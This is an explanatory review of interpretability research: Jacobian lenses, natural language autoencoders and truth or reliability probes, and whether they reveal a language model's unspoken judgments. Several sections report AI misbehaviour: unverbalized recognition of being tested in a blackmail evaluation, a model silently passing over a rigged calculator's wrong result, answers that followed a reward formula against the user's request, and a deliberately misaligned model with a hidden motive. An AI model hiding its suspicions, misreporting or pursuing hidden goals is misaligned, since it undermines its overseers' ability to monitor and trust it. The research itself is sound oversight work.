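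Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, are more confident that the words record judgments. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned from several experts, they describe the words for the search results as "covert thoughts". They also suggest that words active at once may be facets of a single state of mind. If so, "fake", "false" and "fraud" express the same assessment, and finding all three shouldn't count as more evidence than finding one.

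The search results are also a single example that the researchers selected, and the lens provides a great many words to select from. They examined 25 layers, about 14 of them in the useful middle range. For a report of 300 tokens, the ten top words at each position and layer come to

$$300 \times 14 \times 10 = 42{,}000$$

entries. Many of these are repeats, but someone looking for signs of suspicion has a good chance of finding a few.

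The most helpful evidence would be the base rate at which "fake" and "injection" appear when the search results are genuine. Outsiders can't measure this in Claude, because its weights are not public. But Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model. Researchers could give such a model genuine and fabricated results on the same topic, count the words expressing suspicion that the lens finds in each case, and then swap those words in the activations to see whether the summary changes.

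## Translating activations into sentences with natural language autoencoders

The Jacobian lens can put "fake" at the top of a list, but the list doesn't show what the model considers fake. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, which can identify what the model is judging. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method and applied it to Claude models. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test, but an NLA description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

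These descriptions are hard to verify. They often contain invented details, and the model that writes them may add conclusions that were not in the activations.

### Two models and a round trip

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study (the target). The verbalizer receives a single activation, in a slot where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and computes an activation from it. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared distance

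$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) and the one being described is (5, 5). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 3² + 4² = 25. If the reconstructor produces (4, 3) from the description, the squared error is 1² + 2² = 5, so the FVE for this activation is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8. The NLAs for the Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

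Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to get closer to the original activation. Training never compares a description with a correct one, because nobody knows the correct description of an activation.

Unmodified copies of the model were a poor starting point because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. The verbalizer thus first learned from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses, based on the text, about what happens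 inside another model. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

### Why a false description can score well

In the example, "a blogger who makes things up" and "a blogger who is very sure of himself" might both lead the reconstructor to (4, 3) and so get the same score, although only the first is a judgment of reliability. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

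*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this on one publicly released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to judge between the verbalizer's description of an activation and a rival description. The reconstructor picked the verbalizer's description in all 320 comparisons where the rival described an activation from another conversation. When the rival differed only in a single claim, which was false of the conversation, it picked the verbalizer's description 60.2% of the time. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so this result is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance and could be luck.

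The second test had only 35 cases, and its scoring assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. If the replaced claim was already false, the judge had no reason to prefer the original. But this is the right comparison for unspoken assessments, because two descriptions of a writer could also be identical except for one claim, with "the writer seems careless" in one and "the writer seems careful" in the other.

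Descriptions can become less informative while reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B throughout training. Every test score rose at first, but the descriptions later became worse at revealing when a book was written, while reconstruction kept improving. Descriptions could also come to omit a judgment of an author that makes up a tiny part of the activation, because leaving it out would hardly affect the reconstruction error.

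The two parts could also have developed a private code, in which English words no longer have their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

### Traits of the writer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions recover information the activations should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. Results improved during training for the NLAs of three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test. They point out that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all their tests, so these scores aren't evidence that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

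Bazzani and Mossing therefore chose properties that Qwen3-8B is bad at naming: the age group of a blogger, the native language of someone writing in English, and the period of a book. They asked the model to name each property using 32 wordings of the question, once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight random positions in the text. With almost every wording, Qwen did better from the descriptions than from the text, so its activations seem to contain information about writers that it doesn't give when asked.

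However, the verbalizer may contribute some of this itself. It was initially trained on lists written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Qwen, and may have learned from them to notice clues that Qwen overlooks. From the text alone, Claude Opus 4.8 named all three properties much more accurately than Qwen did, so the text contains clues that a stronger model can use.

The case closest to an impression of a person is the message about vodka that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, while the Jacobian lens did not. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign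 languages.

They later found the likely cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not. The descriptions therefore reflected something real, but a model trained on such pairs may only have been preparing to write Russian, and the verbalizer may have turned this into a claim about the user's native language.

### Unspoken recognition of a test

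The sentence about a constructed scenario comes from a version of the blackmail test in which the potential victim is an engineer. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. To measure how common such suspicions are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

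Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that this method found awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. It was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, where the model never said it suspected a test. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never said it was in a test.

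The 26% is not a measure of how strongly the model suspects a test. If each description had the same independent chance $p$ of being graded as aware, the rate per transcript would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

which reaches 26% when $p$ is only 0.6%. A few stray mentions are therefore enough. They would have to be much rarer in real conversations, though, where a rate below 1% implies a $p$ below 0.02%. Random errors by the verbalizer can't explain that difference.

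Differences in the texts might explain this. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, but that phrase could just name a type of question (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions) that a student might also ask a chatbot. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to rule this out by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, which should make the model less likely to suspect a test. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. But a verbalizer that relied on the style of the text would also mention tests less often after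 such a rewrite.

They also steered the model towards and away from an activation direction associated with being tested. The model's measured awareness of being tested rose and fell as expected in all six evaluations. This is better evidence that the descriptions follow the activations. However, adding a direction related to tests could make a description mention tests without changing what the model concludes about its situation.

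The method also misses suspicions. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 positions are a small sample of a long response. Even descriptions of positions right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it.

Recognising a test means assessing a situation, which is close to assessing a person but not the same. "Designed to manipulate me" implies that someone has bad intentions, but doesn't specify whether that is the user, the engineer or someone else. A model could recognise a benchmark problem without forming any view of whoever sent it.

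### Invented details and independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Most of the false claims are related to the text's topic. For instance, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were true more often when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several nearby positions rather than appearing once.

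They advise readers to look for themes rather than single claims, to give more weight to claims that recur, and to confirm important findings with other methods. But a verbalizer's mistaken habit would also recur, because nearby activations have much in common and go through the same verbalizer. The advice about recurrence is also based on claims about the text, which anyone can check, whereas claims about unspoken assessments are about the model.

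Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model, the judge, rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge is instructed not to reward or penalise statements about the author's intent or the model's inner state, which matter most here, because it can't check them.

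In one test, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate method, which estimates how features of a sparse autoencoder influence the output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception at the position of the misreported result, but the separate method did not confirm that.

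Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of a description affects the model's output. While the model was writing a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference between the two reconstructions:

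$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z_{\text{original}})$$

This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers even though the user had asked for odd ones. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. The edit didn't name the desired answer, so this result is stronger evidence than the rhyme result that a description can capture something the model uses.

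### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A verbalizer might recover what the text was about and then infer the rest itself. If an activation reveals that a blogger dated a fire to 31 June, a capable verbalizer could describe the blogger as unreliable even if the target model had not used the date. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this objection on two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. They define privileged information as information available from the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

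They first used questions about facts such as a country's currency. A model that saw only the text and the question did at least as well as the verbalizers that read the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 64% correct, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. These answers were as accurate as LIT's on most of the questions. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer reads anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

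Next, they trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. When the facts fit the stereotypes associated with each person's name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical answers better than the facts the model had learned. A description of a writer as careless could likewise come from the verbalizer's own stereotype of such writers.

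In a final experiment, the verbalizer had learned facts about invented people that the target had not. A faithful translation would contain none of these facts, but LIT named 12 to 45% of them correctly, depending on the type of fact. It averaged 27%, compared with 24% when the target had learned the facts too. However, each type had at most ten possible answers, so a verbalizer that had learned the options could get 10% or more right by guessing. A linear probe on the activations of a target that had learned the facts averaged only 25%, so those activations may have held little information about the facts.

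Activation oracles, related models that answer a specific question about an activation, face the same objection. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) write that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may be recovering the text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an informal check in which a model's account of a film contained three errors. An oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were errors. Asking the model about its statements worked about as well.

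Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that an NLA's verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole text, so it has less to base its own inferences on, though they accept that it could still make some. In their most impressive practical result, investigators found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA, compared with under 3% without one. This doesn't settle whether the verbalizer got the motive from the activation, because it had started as a copy of that same model and could already have had information about the motive in its weights.

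Experiments that change the activation while keeping the text the same are a better test of whether NLAs use information beyond the text. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts to Qwen's activations as it processed unrelated documents. During training, their NLAs got better at naming the added concepts, which the text alone couldn't have revealed. But each addition was as large as a typical activation at that layer, and an unspoken judgment is probably much smaller.

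In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs on models trained to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each secret-keeping version and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. NLAs can therefore sometimes reveal what a target has learned, at least when that is a single word that training has made prominent.

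Even an accurate description may not help predict what a model does. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

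### One text, two opinions of its author

Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which two models respond differently, and checking whether a verbalizer's answer changes with the activations it receives. To create such a pair of models for judgments of an author, researchers could invent a blogger and train two copies of a model on articles about him. Later investigations would confirm his stories in one copy's articles and refute them in the other's. Asking both copies about him directly would show whether they had acquired opposite opinions.

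Both copies would then summarise the same new report, which carries the blogger's byline, and the researchers would keep only the cases in which neither summary comments on his reliability. An NLA trained on the original model, which has no information about him, would describe each copy's activations at the end of the report, before the copy starts to write. A grader would decide whether each description expresses trust or distrust, without knowing which copy it came from.

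The text up to that point is identical, so a verbalizer that relied on the text alone would be right half the time. With 200 different reports, guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be hard to attribute to luck. Reports by a second blogger, who appears in neither copy's training data, would be a control. If the descriptions differed in the same way for him, the training would have made one copy more suspicious in general.

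The researchers could also train an NLA from each copy and swap the verbalizers. The table shows what the descriptions should express under each explanation.

| Activation from | Verbalizer from | If it reads the activation | If it adds its own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting copy | Trusting copy | Trust | Trust |
| Trusting copy | Distrusting copy | Trust | Distrust |
| Distrusting copy | Trusting copy | Distrust | Trust |
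| Distrusting copy | Distrusting copy | Distrust | Distrust |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. An NLA trained from the target, as in the Claude audits, always falls in the first or last row, so it can't distinguish them. If the descriptions followed the activations, the researchers could change "unreliable" to "reliable" in a description, steer the distrusting copy along the resulting difference in activations, and see whether its summary gives more space to the blogger's account.

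## When a decoded signal counts as the model's own assessment

The experiment with two copies of a model could show that one copy's activations link the blogger to unreliability while the other's do not. But the distrusting copy might only represent what its training articles said about him, without having a view of its own. An argument from "a probe can read it" to "the model has judged it" has four steps:

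1. A probe separates texts by reliable and unreliable sources.
2. It can do so because the activations contain information about reliability, not just about something that accompanies it, such as style.
3. The model treats this information as a true claim, for example that the blogger is unreliable, and acts on it.
4. The claim is the model's own view, not its representation of what somebody else thinks.

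Controls, transfer tests and steering help with the first three steps, but few experiments test whose view it is.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat each condition as a matter of degree and leave open whether any model has beliefs. The conditions are written for beliefs that a sentence is true, so they also apply to assessments that can be stated as sentences, such as "the blogger is unreliable".

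Accuracy means that the decoded answers are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. The probe for news outlets comes close to meeting this condition, since its predicted credibility scores roughly match professional ratings. The probe for reviewers' trustworthiness in Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't meet it, because its accuracy could be due to chance. The condition is hard to apply to judgments of people because it requires labels that researchers are sure of. Herrmann and Levinstein would exclude "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from a test set as too contentious, and whether a stranger seems trustworthy is not much more settled.

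A coherent representation gives the same reading for two sentences with the same meaning and opposite readings for a sentence and its negation. If a probe gives "the inspector is reliable" a probability of 0.9, it should give "the inspector is not reliable" about 0.1. The credibility scores for news outlets were only partly coherent. They kept their pattern when Liao and Cao translated the articles, but the ranking of the outlets changed when the question was worded differently.

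Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Pradhan and Goley's probe for methodological style largely meets this condition, but their probe for invalid statistics does not, because its direction flipped between disease and venture capital. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips with the subject as a different decoding method. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that researchers can't easily read.

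To meet the criterion of use, the model must rely on the representation as one would rely on a belief. Steering with the tabloid feature lowered the credibility score of *The New York Times*, so that feature at least affects the answer. The direction for clinical evidence fails the criterion, because steering along it changed the model's expressed certainty no more than steering along random directions did.

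The condition also requires the effect to make sense given the changed belief. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone leaving the house in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an intervention makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend the newspaper, the sensible choice given that false belief. A direction that merely makes "No" more likely would not have this effect. In the fire example, making the model represent the blogger as reliable should lead it to give arson more weight in the summary.

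A representation can be accurate, coherent and uniform without being the model's own view. It might instead represent whether most people would trust an outlet, which could meet the same conditions wherever most people are right. The best way to distinguish the two is to check which one the model uses when it has to decide for itself. If it relies on popular opinion whenever it does so, there is little reason to say that it holds a different view.

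### The failure on negated sentences

An earlier failure motivated these conditions. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes for LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. The probes did well on ordinary statements about unfamiliar subjects, but five of six did worse than chance on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

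A probe that ignores the word "not" can do worse than chance, because it gives the negated sentence the same score as the original and is wrong every time. Adding 550 negated statements from another subject to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test statements, did not solve the problem. The label-free method by Burns and colleagues was only 50 to 57% accurate on such sentences, although it learns from pairs of opposite statements.

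Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a property that only coincides with truth in the training data. Their candidates included "true and contains no negation", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia" and "believed by person X".

Later probes handle negation better, partly because researchers now train them on it. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used roughly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and found true and false ones well separated in 16 open models. So the 2023 result is evidence against those particular probes, and much weaker evidence that models don't represent truth. But adding negations to the data removes only one shortcut. Probes could also be detecting what is commonly believed, which is much harder to separate from what is true because researchers need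 statements whose truth they can agree on.

### Why a probe and an answer can disagree

Suppose a probe classifies a source as unreliable, but the model calls the source reliable when asked. Before concluding that the model is withholding a judgment, researchers have to consider other explanations. The probe may have had training that the model didn't get, the probe may detect a feature of the text, the activations may represent somebody else's view, or the model may have understood the question differently.

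The difference in training was already a concern in 2023, when *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues) compared probes with direct answers from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. The largest gap was on a set of true and false factual claims, where GPT-J's answers were 50.4% accurate and the probe's were 71.0%. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on correct answers, its own answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and less accurate on the third, by 1.7 points.

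They also compared the confidence of the probe and the model when the two disagreed. If the model gives a wrong answer 70% probability and the probe gives the right one 52%, the probe is scored as correct even though it barely favors the right answer. Cases where both were confident and the probe was right would be consistent with a model that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. These were common only for the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. In four of six combinations of model and dataset, averaging the probabilities from the probe and the answers was more accurate than using the probe alone, so the answers contained some information that the probe lacked.

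Both models are far weaker than current ones, so these proportions may no longer hold, but the check is still useful. For instance, Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on readers' ratings of reviewers, and the models then did about as well as the best probes.

A probe may also detect a feature of the text, as the word counts suggested for the clinical claims. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a case that a simple word count might not have exposed. They wanted a probe for what a character feels even when it doesn't show, so they generated dialogues in which speakers hide their emotions or talk about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with under 7% by chance.

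They then ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents. Even the highest-scoring passages had low scores and little discernible emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The same could be true of Deas and McKeown's probes for warmth and competence, which also learned from invented messages.

A misunderstanding can make both the probe and the answer correct. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, distinguish three things that a truth probe might measure when a claim follows other text:

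- whether the claim is true regardless of that text
- whether it is true assuming that the text is right
- whether it is true given how likely the model considers the text to be right

A prompt might state that December isn't part of New York's winter, then claim that the city's days are shortest in December. That claim is true in fact but false if the prompt's premise is accepted, so a probe's output could reflect one standard and the model's answer the other. Questions about credibility are similarly ambiguous because they can be about an outlet or one of its articles. Researchers can word the question in several explicit ways and check whether the gap between the probe and the answer closes. For warmth in Llama-3.1 8B, it mostly closed when the question treated the writer as a third party.

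### Whose view the activations represent

To predict text, a model has to keep track of what other people think and feel. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting directions respond to the emotion that matters at the current point in the text and aren't permanently tied to any one character.

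In another experiment, the researchers varied the emotions of a human and an AI assistant independently in invented dialogues. The direction for the human's emotion during the human's turn was very similar to the direction for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. A separate set of directions, nearly at right angles to these, represented the emotion of whoever was not speaking. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model thus seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, but not itself from everybody else.

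Nobody has shown that distrust works in the same way. If it does, a "distrust" direction would respond to the blogger's suspicion of the fire inspector while the model processes the blogger's report, and to the assistant's suspicion of the blogger while the model writes the reply. A researcher who measures this direction at the end of the report could mistake the blogger's attitude for the model's.

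The position where a signal is read can help show whether it is the model's own assessment. The emotion readings just before the assistant's reply correlated with those during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. But a reading just before the reply may reflect only the tone planned for the reply.

A signal decoded from somebody's words doesn't always represent that person's attitude, either. In the message about a Tylenol overdose, the user writes "I feel really great right now", but in the later layers the direction for "terrified" is more active on the user's words than when the dose is safe. The user isn't terrified, so Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. It could also be the reaction the model would expect from anyone who read the message.

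In role-play, the opposite may happen, with the answer expressing someone else's view while the activations don't. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each one, they used a truth probe to compare false claims the person would have believed with false claims on the same topics the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

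Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made the model adopt the role in 98% of tests, but it raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. When the model stated one of these beliefs and the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it defended the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. The model's initial answers followed the character, but the probe's scores and the model's responses to the challenge mostly followed modern knowledge.

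More intensive training had a larger effect. Teaching a model a character's worldview from a written description raised the share of defended beliefs to 62% and increased the probe's score by 0.12. The probe's score rose most after training that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model learns from a narrow set of harmful examples and then behaves badly in general. After that training, the score for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities rose by 0.28. A model with this training may no longer be playing a part in the way the model playing Darwin is.

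The figures for Darwin and the others also imply that the false beliefs of past eras scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, well above the average false statement. The probe may therefore respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds, or to how many people have believed it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. They trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would believe from those the character would reject. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. So researchers can decode a modern view or a character's view from the same model, depending on the labels they use.

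The assistant is arguably a character too. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author who writes the assistant's part. When a model tells nearly every user that they seem warm, it may be answering as a polite assistant would, and a probe that finds a colder impression could be detecting something that isn't part of that role. That impression would be an unspoken assessment in one sense, but it could belong either to the assistant or to the network that produces the assistant's words. Steering could show which of the two matters for the assistant's behaviour.

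### How stable the directions are

A person who distrusts a blogger usually still distrusts them a minute later. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs in models need this kind of stability, but a probe is hard to interpret if its readings change for unrelated reasons.

One such reason is how researchers define the categories. Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including statements that are neither true nor false. This last group included statements about well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and statements with invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). The researchers then relabelled one kind as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its classifications changed. Relabelling fiction changed at most 8.2% of the classifications, while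 relabelling statements with invented names changed up to 40%.

The effect is easy to reproduce in the two-number example, where reliable sources average (2, 1) and unreliable ones (0, 1), and a text with the activation (1.6, 3) counts as reliable. Suppose the researcher now adds an equal number of unknown blogs to the unreliable group, and these blogs average (0, 3). The unreliable average becomes (0, 2), so the direction is

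$$\theta = (2, 1) - (0, 2) = (2, -1)$$

The two group averages now score 3 and −2, so the threshold is 0.5. The same text scores 2×1.6 − 3 = 0.2 and counts as unreliable. The model hasn't changed, and this verdict depends on the researcher's decision to treat unknown sources as unreliable, so it isn't the model's own assessment.

The surrounding text can also change a probe's reading. Schouten and colleagues put related, unrelated or scrambled sentences in front of a claim. The related sentences changed the reading, as they should, but the others often did too. In a causal test, moving the activation for a premise along the truth direction affected the reading for a claim that depends on that premise, so the models do seem to use these directions when they draw inferences.

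Further training can change the direction itself. In experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, the truth directions before and after training for emergent misalignment had a cosine of about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. The old probe still detected the shift in false claims, but anyone using a detector on a regularly updated model would have to keep checking the detector.

The meaning of a probe's score may change within a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then kept the probe fixed and had a user ask the model to answer again. In the 81 cases where the model gave a wrong answer both times, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it should have stayed low if the probe measured truth. The score also rose when the user supplied the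 right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer.

Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true. The model's stated confidence moved the other way, falling by about 0.10 on average when the user asked again. So the two can't both measure a single underlying confidence.

When Tran tested the probes on questions outside their training data, the rise held up in Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and Llama-3-8B, but not in four other models. The score also rose by 0.32 in the 14 cases where the second wrong answer differed from the first, so some of the rise may come from being asked twice rather than from keeping an answer. Tran did not intervene in the activations. Still, a reliability probe trained on activations from the end of a report needs a separate test before anyone applies it to a later point in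 the conversation.

### Models with a known hidden answer

Most of these doubts arise because nobody knows what the model's assessment is. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a 2023 paper from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues avoided this problem by building models for which the right reading is known. They fine-tuned models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. A good probe should recover the correct answer even when the model gives the wrong one.

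They trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the model's answers for Alice and its answers for Bob. If the model's answers scored 0.9 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, for instance, this would put the probe at

$$0.3 + 0.89 \times (0.9 - 0.3) \approx 0.83$$

The probe recovered 75% of the gap on questions harder than those in its training data. Probes in the middle layers were the most independent of the model's output. So the models' activations contained the correct answer even when their output was wrong, and a simple probe could find it without any examples of Bob's errors.

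This success may not carry over to judgments that models weren't trained to make. The fine-tuning taught the models to work out the correct answer whenever Alice's name appeared, so we would expect that answer to be easy to decode. No comparable training teaches a model to judge every blogger it summarises. The questions also have definite answers, which provide clean labels for the probe, whereas careful readers can disagree about whether a writer is trustworthy. Even in this experiment, the probe might be detecting what Alice would say rather than the model's own assessment, since Alice is always right.

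A closer test would plant assessments of sources. Researchers could train a model on invented outlets with known records, have it rate them honestly for Alice and call them all reliable for Bob, and then check whether a detector finds the honest ratings when the model responds to Bob. They would also need a second model, trained on the same outlets but without information about their records. If the detector finds confident judgments in that model too, it is reporting assessments that the model has no basis for making.
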